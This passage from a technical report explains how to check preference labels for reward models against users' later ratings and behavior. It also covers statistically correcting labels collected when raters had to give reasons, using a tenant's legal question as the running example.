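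Users may also defend a response because they acted on it. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. Self-justification could explain the gaps, but it could also be that motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

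This could bias a comparison if one response prompts more action than the other. In the trial, 75.6% of people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. If following advice raised ratings by one point whatever its quality, a difference of 16 percentage points would add 0.16 points to one group's average. For the tenant, B is more likely to prompt action because it explains how to file. The team should record whether users acted, but D must include everyone who answered. Comparing only users who followed the advice would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the response affects who follows it.

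The users may also want different things than the raters do. If the raters are engineers and the users are worried tenants, both arms may predict the users' ratings poorly. The test can still show which arm predicts those users' ratings better, but the result may not apply to other users.

### A follow-up that asks for reasons

A follow-up survey that asks users to explain their ratings can reintroduce the effect the team is trying to evaluate. If giving reasons makes raters put more weight on features that are easy to name, it may do the same to users. Users' ratings would then tend to agree with the labels from raters who gave reasons, even if the ratings they would have given without explaining them would not.

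Asking users to explain a rating they have already given can help researchers interpret it, but users who expect the question may rate differently. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a follow-up survey reminded participants how their trust in chatbots had changed between two earlier ratings and asked what they'd had in mind. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for written comments with the ratings and paid bonuses for substantive ones. One of their participants said the repeated surveys had made her more conscious of how affirming the chatbot was, and that she had become more skeptical of its feedback.

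The team should therefore ask users for one number, lock it, and only then invite comments, without mentioning them in advance. It doesn't need an immediate rating, because D compares two groups of users at the same later date. An immediate rating could make users stick to their first answer or think harder about the response. A team that wants to know how much satisfaction changes over time can ask a random half of users for an immediate rating and check whether their later ratings differ from the other half's.

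### Choosing the delay

The delay should be long enough for the advice to have consequences but short enough for users to remember the response. A programmer knows within minutes whether code runs, and a cook knows the same evening whether a recipe worked, but a tenant may have to wait months for a hearing. The team can therefore set a different delay for each type of question, as long as it is the same for both responses.

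Waiting at least a few days also lets the first impression fade. In experiments for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the shift could be a recency effect, so they added a month-long randomized study. Most women in the poster study had owned their posters for about that long before the follow-up call.

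Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension asked users for a second rating when the words in an email overlapped enough with those in earlier conversations. This can catch users just after a booking or a decision, but in the disagreement-pair test it could reach different kinds of tenants depending on which response they saw. A tenant who reads B may file a claim and get an email from the court, while one who reads A may do nothing and get no email. Asking for the second rating on a date fixed in advance avoids this problem.

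If the right delay is unclear, the team can randomly assign half of the users to answer after three days and half after four weeks. With 400 answers at each delay, the team could detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more between the responses at each delay. Asking everyone twice would keep the larger sample, but the first survey might influence the answers to the second.

### Cost, harm and privacy

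At $2 each, 800 follow-ups cost $1,600, less than a twentieth of what fifteen labels per arm cost in the example. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because a four-week delay, plus a few weeks to recruit users and label pairs, could make the result too late for the model it was supposed to improve.

The test can also harm users. If the team already knows that A gives the wrong filing deadline, it can't reasonably show A to a tenant who might lose money by relying on it. *RLHS* simulated outcomes partly to avoid exposing people to real consequences. But if the team leaves out every pair with a known serious error, it removes many of the cases in which asking for reasons may have helped raters most, which could make the rationale arm look worse than it is. The team can avoid this selection by showing responses to users before raters label them, when nobody knows about the errors yet.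 If raters later find a serious error, the team should warn the user, keep the pair in the analysis, and record the warning.

A delayed survey also requires the team to record which user had which conversation. Sharma and colleagues could study trends over a year only in conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps other conversations for a limited time. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what users did in later ones. For the disagreement-pair test, the team needs to store the prompt, both responses, which one the user saw, and a way to contact the user, but not everything the user did between the conversation and the survey.

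Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected browsing histories but kept them on participants' own computers. At each follow-up, the extension showed participants the period it would cover, and it could upload only the relevant sites, with their permission. Even so, one participant described the research as "a bit personal".

In a live service, the team also needs users' permission to show their prompts to raters. Users may be most reluctant to give it for questions about illness, debt or a failing relationship, where a warm answer could matter most. If they decline, the test will mostly cover questions that people don't mind sharing, and its results on warmth may not hold for the rest. The team should ask for permission before showing a response, so that the response can't influence who agrees.

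## Checking labels against what users later do

Many users never answer a follow-up survey, and those who do may misjudge how much a response helped them. What users do later can provide evidence without a survey. A tenant might copy a draft letter into an email, come back an hour later with the same question, or stop using the service. A chat service may already record much of this behavior, but the same action can have several explanations.

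### What each behavior tracks

| Behavior | Target preference it comes closest to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | Later satisfaction, if the user mainly wanted the result | Skilled users succeed despite a poor response |
| Keeping the code | Considered judgment, once the user has run it | Users keep bad code they never test and delete good code when plans change |
| Reusing the answer | Immediate liking | Users often copy text before checking it |
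| Asking the question again | Later satisfaction, in reverse | Users who gave up, or who believe a wrong answer, don't ask again |
| Returning to the service | Later satisfaction with the service as a whole | Habit and a lack of alternatives also bring users back |

Checking too soon can make a wrong answer look successful. A tenant who believes response A's 60-day deadline has no reason to ask again until the real 30-day deadline has passed, so a team that checks for repeated questions within a day will count A as a success. A tenant who reads B may send three more messages that afternoon with new questions, because B explained how to file a claim. The team should count repeats of the same question separately from new questions.

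### When people prefer what doesn't help them

The experiment most like preference labeling is in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 126 people answered math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Before each question, they compared two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of which they had picked.

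The researchers scored each plan by how often people answered correctly on the first try and how quickly they did it, adjusting for each person's skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each plan was used only about seven times on average, so the researchers must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful plan. That would pull the agreement towards 50% even if people chose well. But people were about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had picked. This comparison averages over many attempts, so it doesn't depend on identifying the better plan for each question.

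One question was how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most people picked a plan that started with her points for the whole season. Of those who used it, 30% answered correctly on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the other plan, which worked with points per game. The researchers suggest that people chose the more familiar method. Six reward models did little better than people, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time.

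A team could repeat Balepur and colleagues' study but require a random half of the participants to give reasons for their choices, which the original didn't ask for. If those participants then did better with the plans they picked than with those they rejected, while the others didn't, requiring reasons would have made their choices better predictors of what helps them. The original study cost $4,000. Its questions had checkable answers, so the same test would be harder to run on personal advice.

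*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that preferences and performance diverged, this time in programming. It gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete coding tasks with help from one of several language models or none. People accepted 5% of the code suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from the smaller CodeLlama-7b, and they rated the larger model less helpful. Yet compared with people without AI, who averaged 400 seconds per task, people with the larger model took 64 seconds less and people with the smaller model took 10 seconds more. This evidence is modest, because neither the difference in acceptance (p = 0.19) nor the 64-second saving (p = 0.12) was statistically significant.

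Whether people kept the code matched the time savings better. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the program, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from the larger model lasted longer than those from the smaller one. But this measure leaves out suggestions that people rejected. Suppose each model makes 1,000 suggestions. People accept 50 from the larger model and keep 40, and they accept 90 from the smaller one and keep 54. The larger model has the better retention rate, 80% against 60%, although people kept less of its code. A team comparing two responses should count the code kept as a share of all the responses it showed.

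### When people misjudge how much a tool helped

Trying a tool doesn't always correct a mistaken impression of it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list real tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but after the study they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. A follow-up survey would have recorded this mistaken estimate.

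After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them had used for the tasks, even though it hadn't saved them time. It may still have been worth using, since some developers said that working with AI took less effort. So continued use of a tool can reflect a real preference even when the tool doesn't make people faster.

The slowdown applies to AI tools from early 2025. METR, the research organization that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks the real speedup is probably larger.

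In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt answers this large. One is that its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

### Engagement is not value

When a team can't measure whether a task succeeded, it may look at how much people use the service. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically why this can fail. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

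Their model divides a user into a thoughtful self and an impulsive self. While the thoughtful self is interested, each item on the platform is worth v on average, and consuming it costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability q. Once that interest ends, the user gains nothing from further items but still pays W for each one. The impulsive self makes the user continue with probability p each time. On average, for a user who visits,

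session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user consumes five items and gains 5. If the platform made the content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9, the session would double to ten items and the user would gain 10. The platform could also double the session by making the content harder to put down, raising p to 5/6, but then the user would gain nothing, and would stop visiting if p rose any higher.

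If making content more compelling also makes it more valuable, session length and benefit can rise together up to a point. A warm response that invites the tenant to keep talking may comfort them, or it may delay the filing of the claim. We can't tell which happened from conversation length alone, so we can't use it to judge whether raters were right to prefer the warm response.

In this model, the thoughtful self decides whether to visit, so returning is better evidence of benefit to the user than a long session is. But a user returns whenever the expected benefit is positive, however small. The model also assumes that users estimate this benefit correctly, but the developers in the study by Becker and colleagues misjudged at least the effect on their speed.

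### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Some behaviors are clearer evidence of value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as hidden and use everything a user did with an item to estimate the probability that the user valued it. To connect behavior to value, they rely on one trusted signal, called an anchor. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that a user who presses it almost never values the tweet. With this anchor, their model learned to treat a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click.

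As a simplified example, suppose 5% of a chat service's users press a "This didn't help" button, and only users who got an unhelpful response press it. The team assumes that half of all responses are unhelpful, so 10% of users with an unhelpful response press the button. Suppose also that dissatisfied users are equally willing to press it whether they copy the response or ask the question again. Among users who copied the response, 2% press the button, so 20% of those responses were unhelpful (0.02 / 0.10). Among users who asked again, 8% press it, so 80% of those responses were unhelpful.

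The assumption that half of all responses fail affects these percentages, but not which behavior is the better sign. The full method can also allow the chance of pressing the button to depend on other behavior. To estimate that dependence, Milli and colleagues compare tweets shown at random with tweets chosen by an algorithm, and assume that the random ones are less valuable on average.

The anchor signal must also carry information about value whatever else the user did, must not cause the other behaviors, and must mean the same thing whatever came before it. In preference data, warmth could also bias the comparison by making dissatisfied users less likely to press the button. Suppose A and B each fail 40% of users, but only 5% of those dissatisfied with A press the button, because A was kind, compared with 10% of those dissatisfied with B. The button rates are then 2% and 4%. If the team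 divided both rates by 10%, it would conclude that A failed 20% of users and B failed 40%.

### Predicting a slow outcome

A court may take months to decide whether the tenant gets the deposit back. A surrogate index predicts such an outcome from early behavior, so that a team can compare two responses sooner. The team first uses data on past users to calculate

m(s, x) = average final outcome for users with early behavior s and background x

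It then applies m to the users in a new experiment:

estimated effect = average m for users shown B − average m for users shown A

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method, which Athey and colleagues developed. The central one, surrogacy, is that among users with the same background and early behavior, knowing which response they saw doesn't help predict the final outcome. The second, which random assignment ensures, is that nothing unmeasured influences both which response users saw and their outcome. The third is that early behavior predicts the outcome equally well for past and new users.

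Surrogate indexes have worked reasonably well in business. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from 200 experiments at Netflix to predict effects at 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the later data about 95% of the time. But when the later data showed a significant improvement, the index detected it only 65% to 79% of the time. High overall agreement is easier to get if most changes have no clear effect. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), effects estimated with an index soon became indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Using one to six months of revenue directly to choose whom to target didn't detectably improve on existing practice.

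Requiring reasons can violate the surrogacy assumption. Suppose raters who give no reasons choose A, while raters who must give reasons check the deadline and choose B. The team's early measure is whether tenants copy the response. In past data, 60% of tenants who copied a response recovered their deposits, compared with 30% of those who didn't. More tenants copy A because it includes a friendly letter to the landlord, but many of them then miss the deadline.

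| Response | Tenants who copy it | Recovery predicted by the index | Actual recovery if copied | Actual recovery if not copied | Actual recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 51% | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The index favors A by 6 points, although B leads by 13 points in actual recoveries. Using the index, the team would conclude that requiring reasons had made the label worse, when the requirement had improved it. The index does not capture B's advantage because the correct deadline helps tenants after they copy the response. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar reversal, known as the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

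Recording whether tenants filed within 30 days would capture much of the missing effect. The index might still overstate how much filing on time helps, because determined tenants may be more likely both to file on time and to pursue the landlord in other ways. The team should wait for the final outcome in at least some cases and compare it with the prediction.

### Behavior compared with surveys

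| | Follow-up survey | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 per answer in the earlier example | Very little per user if the service already records it, but much more for supervised tasks |
| Coverage | Users who answer | Nearly all users, but usually only what they do within the service |
| Delay | Any date the team chooses | From seconds for copied text to months for a legal claim |
| Main biases | Nonresponse and mistaken beliefs | Habit, skill and actions with several possible meanings |

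Supervised experiments can be expensive. Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour, and their 246 tasks took about two hours each, so the working time alone would have cost about $74,000.

A service's own records can cover many more users. If about half of users complete a task, 400 users per response are enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. With 20,000 users per response, the team could detect about 1.4 points. But if every user asks a different question, the team also needs labels for 40,000 pairs. It could instead score the pairs with the reward models trained on each arm's labels, and study the pairs where the models disagree. That would test the reward models, which may not reproduce every difference between the arms' labels.

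Both methods can miss what happens outside the conversation. One participant studied by Gebreegziabher and colleagues found parts of a chatbot's response about a meal confusing, needed help from YouTube, and was disappointed with the result. The researchers learned this in an interview, because the participant hadn't rated that conversation. The chatbot's records wouldn't have shown the visit to YouTube either.

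People may not know what drives their choices, so surveys can't always explain them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences with their actual choices. The correlation was only 0.11 among people who were comfortable with AI. It was −0.55 among those who were uncomfortable with it, so they tended to choose the opposite of what they said they wanted. Clarity ratings can also mislead. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities gave higher clarity ratings than people who saw explanations, but there was no statistical evidence that either addition made people more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

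### Why the response has to be assigned at random

As with follow-up ratings, comparing A's users with B's users is fair only if the service chose at random who saw which response. The comparison would be unfair if, for example, the service usually showed A to tenants with simple disputes and B to tenants with difficult ones.

| Type of dispute | Share of A's users | Share of B's users | Success with A | Success with B |
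|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Difficult | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 52% | 38% |

B is 10 points better for both types of dispute, but A appears 14 points better overall. Comparing similar disputes would correct this only if the service had recorded how difficult each one was, and it would still miss unrecorded differences such as how determined the tenant was.

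Letting users choose the response causes the same problem. Balepur and colleagues avoided it by assigning plans at random. If people had instead received the plans they picked, a preferred plan might have appeared helpful only because more skilled people tended to pick it.

The service can show one response less often than the other, but the team would then detect only larger differences. With 10,000 users and a success rate of around 50%, the smallest difference the team could detect would be about 4.7 points if a random 10% of users saw one response, compared with 2.8 points for an even split. Users who dislike the first response may ask for another, so the team should count everyone under the response they were assigned first. Otherwise, the results for a response would leave out users who were dissatisfied with it.

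## Correcting a dataset that was collected with reasons

If checks against users suggest that requiring reasons moved the labels away from the target preference, the team will probably want to correct the labels before it considers collecting new ones. Collecting 20,000 labels at four minutes each takes about 1,333 hours, which costs $20,000 at $15 an hour.

### What the labels can't show

Suppose every label came from a rater who had to give reasons, and a reward model fitted to the labels puts a weight of 0.5 on warmth and 1.0 on facts. Raters may have had those weights all along, or the requirement to give reasons may have changed them from 1.0 on warmth and 0.5 on facts, as in the first version of the tenant example. Both explanations predict the same labels, so another million labels from the same form wouldn't help the team choose between them. In statistical terms, the rationale effect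 is not identified.

The team can correct the dataset by making a strong assumption, such as that asking for reasons has the same size of effect as in another project. But no published estimate of this effect exists for human preferences between AI responses, so a calibration sample is safer. The team draws pairs at random from the dataset and has raters label them again without giving reasons. At two minutes each, 1,000 labels take 33 hours and cost $500.

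The new raters may differ from the original ones in ways unrelated to the form they use. In the earlier relabeling example, the original labels and the new labels without reasons differed by 7 points, but the requirement to give reasons accounted for only 4 of them. A team that wants to remove only the effect of that requirement should therefore randomly assign the new raters to label with or without reasons, which raises the cost to $1,500. If the team wants to estimate what the new raters prefer when they don't give reasons, it can skip the group that gives reasons and remove all 7 points.

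### Adding the labeling condition to the reward model

One way to use the calibration sample is to let the reward model depend on how each label was collected. The model for a pair becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B) + T × c × (x(A) − x(B))

This is the feature-weight model from the randomized comparison, with a reward model's score r in place of the original weights. T is 1 if the rater had to give reasons and 0 otherwise, and c is the change in the weight on a feature x, such as warmth. Each feature has its own c. The team fits r and c together on all the labels, then sets T to 0 and scores responses with r alone.

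*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to remove a bias towards long answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then dropped the length term. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

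Dubois and colleagues had no calibration sample. They assumed that length should not matter and removed its entire effect. If a team did the same with factual accuracy, its reward model would stop rewarding accuracy. The condition term removes only the part of a feature's weight that came from asking for reasons.

The added term has to change sign when the responses trade places, as a difference in features does, so a constant would not work. Suppose the software randomly labels one response A and the other B. When the warmer response to the tenant is A, requiring reasons lowers the log-odds of choosing A from 0.5 to −0.5. When the warmer response is B, it raises them from −0.5 to 0.5. The shift is −1 in half of the cases and +1 in the other half, so a fitted constant would be about zero and would correct nothing.

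A constant could capture a habit of choosing the response on the left, but that is a separate problem, which randomizing positions largely solves. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors favoring one position affect a reward model's average loss the same way as errors that favor neither. In its example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and raters get half of the other 20% wrong. This is equivalent to reversing a random 10% of labels.

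In the warmth-and-facts example, the fitted changes are −0.5 for warmth and +0.5 for facts. Setting T to 0 returns the weights to 1.0 for warmth and 0.5 for facts, which raises the share for the tenant's warmer response from 38% back to 62%. If the features vary by about one unit across pairs and are unrelated to each other, 1,000 calibration labels give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 67% for that share.

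More labels given with reasons wouldn't narrow that interval, because the model has only two features and lets the requirement change both weights. The corrected weights therefore come entirely from the calibration sample. Labels given with reasons become useful when the reward depends on many features and the requirement changes the weights of only a few. The model can then learn about code, grammar or missing steps from those labels, while the calibration sample corrects the weight on warmth. This works only if the team correctly names the features whose weights the requirement changes. If the requirement also made raters favor longer responses and length isn't in the condition term, that change stays in the reward.

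Dubois and colleagues also put a weak penalty on the length term. Otherwise a developer could truncate a model's responses to instructions it handled badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. A similar penalty on c can prevent extreme values when the calibration sample is small. But it pulls c towards zero, so it leaves some of the rationale effect in the reward.

### Subtracting a measured shift

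A team that only needs a corrected share doesn't have to model features. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine many possibly biased predictions from a machine-learning model with a small set of trusted measurements. The researcher uses the trusted set to estimate the predictions' average error, then adjusts for it. For preference data, labels given with reasons can serve as the predictions and labels given without reasons as the measurements. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that for an average, this method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

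Suppose a dataset has 21,000 pairs, each with one label from a rater who gave reasons. The team draws 1,000 pairs at random and has raters label them again without giving reasons. In the other 20,000 pairs, raters chose the more factual response 58% of the time. In the 1,000 pairs, that rate was 6 percentage points higher with reasons than without. The corrected estimate of the rate without reasons is therefore 58 − 6 = 52%.

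The precision of that estimate depends on how often the two labels for a calibration pair differ. The standard error is

√( (d − s²) / n + p(1 − p) / N )

where d is the share of calibration pairs whose labels differ, s is the 6-point shift, n is 1,000, p is 58% and N is 20,000. If 30% of the labels differ, the standard error is 1.76 points. Ignoring the 20,000 labels and using only the 1,000 new ones would give 1.58 points, so the correction has made the estimate worse. If 10% differ, the standard error is 1.04 points and the correction is worthwhile. The break-even point in this example is about 24%.

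Real preference labels may well fall on the wrong side of that threshold. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed 32% of their choices when they judged the same pairs again three days later. Participants in Wu's swapped-choice experiment disagreed with the dataset's existing labels on 44% of pairs. Both figures include ordinary inconsistency or differences in taste, which add to the standard error even if asking for reasons has no effect.

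Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid most of this loss by giving the biased labels only as much weight as they deserve:

estimate = clean share + λ × (share with reasons in the 20,000 − share with reasons in the 1,000)

The clean share is the share in the 1,000 labels given without reasons. Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 uses the clean labels alone. The best λ for estimating an average is the covariance between the two kinds of label, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the labels given with reasons. Suppose that, by chance, the more factual response wins 59% of the calibration labels with reasons and 53% of those without. The shift is still 6 points, so the full correction gives 58 − 6 = 52%, while the clean labels alone give 53%. With λ at 0.38, the estimate is 53 + 0.38 × (58 − 59), or about 52.6%.

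| Calibration labels that differ | Best λ | Error, clean labels alone | Error, full correction | Error, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.58 points | 1.04 points | 0.98 points |
| 30% | 0.38 | 1.58 points | 1.76 points | 1.46 points |
| 44% | 0.11 | 1.58 points | 2.12 points | 1.57 points |

Even the tuned version may save little. If 30% of labels differ, its estimate is as precise as one from about 1,180 clean labels alone. The 20,000 labels given with reasons are then worth about 180 clean ones, which would cost $90 to collect. If 10% differ, the 20,000 labels are worth about 1,600 clean ones. These values apply to estimating one share. The labels given with reasons can be worth much more for training a reward model, because they cover 20 times as many pairs as the clean labels.

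Mani and colleagues show that the tuned method is sure to improve on the clean labels alone only in large samples, because the team has to estimate λ from the same small calibration sample. This qualifies the claim by Angelopoulos and colleagues that the method always improves on them. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of calibration pairs. With 1,000 pairs the threshold is 0.03, well below the correlation of 0.40 in the 30% example. But a team that wants a separate correction for each of 50 topics has only 20 pairs per topic, which raises the threshold to 0.24. These thresholds are only a rough guide for preference labels, which have two values.

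Using the same pairs to choose λ and to compute the estimate also makes the standard error look too small. To avoid this, the team can use cross-fitting: choose λ on one half of the calibration sample, compute the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Choosing λ from fewer pairs raises the threshold for 20 pairs again, to about 0.35. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) similarly warns about training a prediction model on the data later used to correct it. It adds that poor predictions don't bias the corrected estimate, as long as the team measures their errors on separate data.

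A pilot can show how large the calibration sample needs to be. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions carry no information. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 52% from an even split, the team would need about 4,900 clean labels if it used those alone. With a tuned correction, it would need about 4,250 if 30% of labels differ, or 2,000 if 10% differ.

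### Carrying the correction into training

Knowing that the overall share should be 52% doesn't tell the reward model which pairs to treat differently. Requiring reasons may have moved some pairs by 24 points and others not at all, so taking 6 points off every pair would be wrong. The training loss, which measures how badly the model fits each label, offers a better place to subtract the bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimization, using labels from AI judges as the biased source. Applied to labels given with reasons, their loss is

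average loss on labels given with reasons − average over calibration pairs of (loss on the label with reasons − loss on the label without)

If labels with reasons favor accuracy too strongly, the second part measures how much that changes the loss and removes the change. When the calibration pairs come from a different source, Xia and colleagues also weight each pair by how likely the main dataset's language model was to produce its two responses. The weights are unnecessary when the pairs are a random sample from the main dataset.

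In their experiments, they reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. For a small model that wrote positive movie reviews, they measured how often its output was more positive than that of the model before preference training. It won 83.9% of comparisons after ordinary training on the mixed labels, 93.3% with the correction, and 96.1% with every label correct. (GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for this task.)

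The gain is encouraging, but random reversals are an easier test than a shift towards one kind of response. Xia and colleagues also didn't compare their correction with training on the restored labels alone, which beat the full correction in the 30% example. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a related correction to image generators trained partly on synthetic preferences.

A large neural network can also keep lowering the corrected loss even if it learns nothing about pairs outside the calibration set. When a calibration pair's two labels disagree, the subtracted part of the loss equals the model's lead for the response chosen without reasons, so the network can lower the loss by increasing that lead. The team should stop training when the fit to separate no-rationale labels stops improving.

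### Reweighting, dropping and relabeling

Reweighting changes how much each label counts without changing the label itself. Of 100 raters who gave reasons for the tenant's pair, 38 chose the warmer response, while the calibrated model predicts that 62 would have done so without giving reasons. Counting each vote for the warmer response as 62/38, or 1.63, and each vote for the other as 38/62, or 0.61, gives the predicted 62–38 split. Uneven weights make the result noisier, so the 100 weighted labels are only as informative as about 80 unweighted ones. Any error in the model's predicted shares also carries over to the weights.

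Dropping the pairs whose winner changed works only if the requirement to give reasons left all the other pairs unchanged. Suppose the team removes every pair in which one response is warmer and the other is more factual. In the remaining pairs, raters who gave reasons still put half as much weight on warmth as on facts, so a reward model trained on those pairs will learn the same shifted weights and will still score the tenant's more factual response higher.

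Relabeling the affected pairs without asking for reasons is better than discarding them because it replaces their labels and keeps the pairs in the dataset. Collecting three new labels for each of 4,000 pairs takes 400 hours and costs $6,000. Pairs that the team doesn't relabel keep any smaller shifts, so the corrected dataset mixes labels collected with and without reasons.

Both dropping and relabeling require the team to decide which pairs were affected. It shouldn't just pick those where an old label and a new one disagree, because labels also differ by chance. Suppose asking for reasons has no effect, and raters choose A 70% of the time in every pair whether or not they are asked. Two labels will then differ on 42% of pairs. If the team drops those pairs, A wins 84% of the rest, because both raters chose A in 49% of the original pairs and both chose B in 9%. This doubles the fitted reward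 difference, even though the original labels needed no correction.

Selecting pairs by their features avoids this. The team can fit the condition term on half of the calibration sample, use it to predict the shift for every pair in the dataset, and relabel those with a large predicted shift. It should then estimate the effect only from the new labels, since the labels used to choose the pairs will tend to exaggerate it. Relabeling a random sample of the other pairs will show whether the selection missed anything. For example, the team might relabel half of the pairs it expects to be affected and 5% of the rest. When it estimates a share for the whole dataset, it should count each relabeled pair twice in the first group and 20 times in the second, to undo the uneven sampling.

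### Why losses built for random noise don't help

Some training methods correct for bad labels without a calibration sample, but they assume that the errors are random. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that each label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. Their loss is

((1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

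On average, this corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. For a single pair, it in effect changes an observed share p to (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which undoes the shift towards 50% that random errors cause.

For the tenant's pair, this method moves the warmer response's share further from its value without reasons. The share is 38% with reasons and 62% without, and with ε at 20%, the method turns 38% into 30%. An older alternative, conservative DPO, adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it, and turns 38% into 43%. Neither method can move the share past 50% while ε is below 50%. Turning 38% into 62% would require an ε of 100%, which would also reverse every pair that the requirement to give reasons hadn't affected.

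Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing different values on held-out data. If the held-out labels also came from raters who gave reasons, they contain the same shift, so the test will favor a model that reproduces it.

Nishimori and colleagues use a different kind of loss that doesn't require knowing the error rate. They prove that it preserves the ranking of responses even when errors favor one position. But they assume that error rates don't depend on what the responses contain and that fewer than half of the labels of either kind are wrong. A rationale effect depends on content, and in a disagreement pair it reverses the majority. These methods are still useful against misclicks, but a team should correct the systematic shift before using one.

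### How label errors show up in a reward model

Wu's label-corruption experiment suggests that a developer could easily miss this kind of damage. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models on the corrupted data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

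The average margin, the chosen response's lead in reward, fell by half at an estimated 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, fell much less. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the labels are pure noise.

This gap is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for random errors. If 16.3% of labels are reversed, a response with a lead of three units wins 80% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and its fitted lead shrinks to 1.4. The response still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. A smaller margin is therefore not always a problem, but corruption also changed which response the model scored higher, in 11% of test pairs at 10% corruption and in 20% at 30%. Accuracy fell so little that many of these changes must have corrected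 wrong answers.

As described earlier, swapping labels did much more damage in close pairs than in clear ones. With 30% of labels swapped, concentrating the swaps in close pairs changed almost as many of DeBERTa's preferences as swapping half of all labels at random, and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Concentrating them in clear pairs changed about as many preferences as random swapping did.

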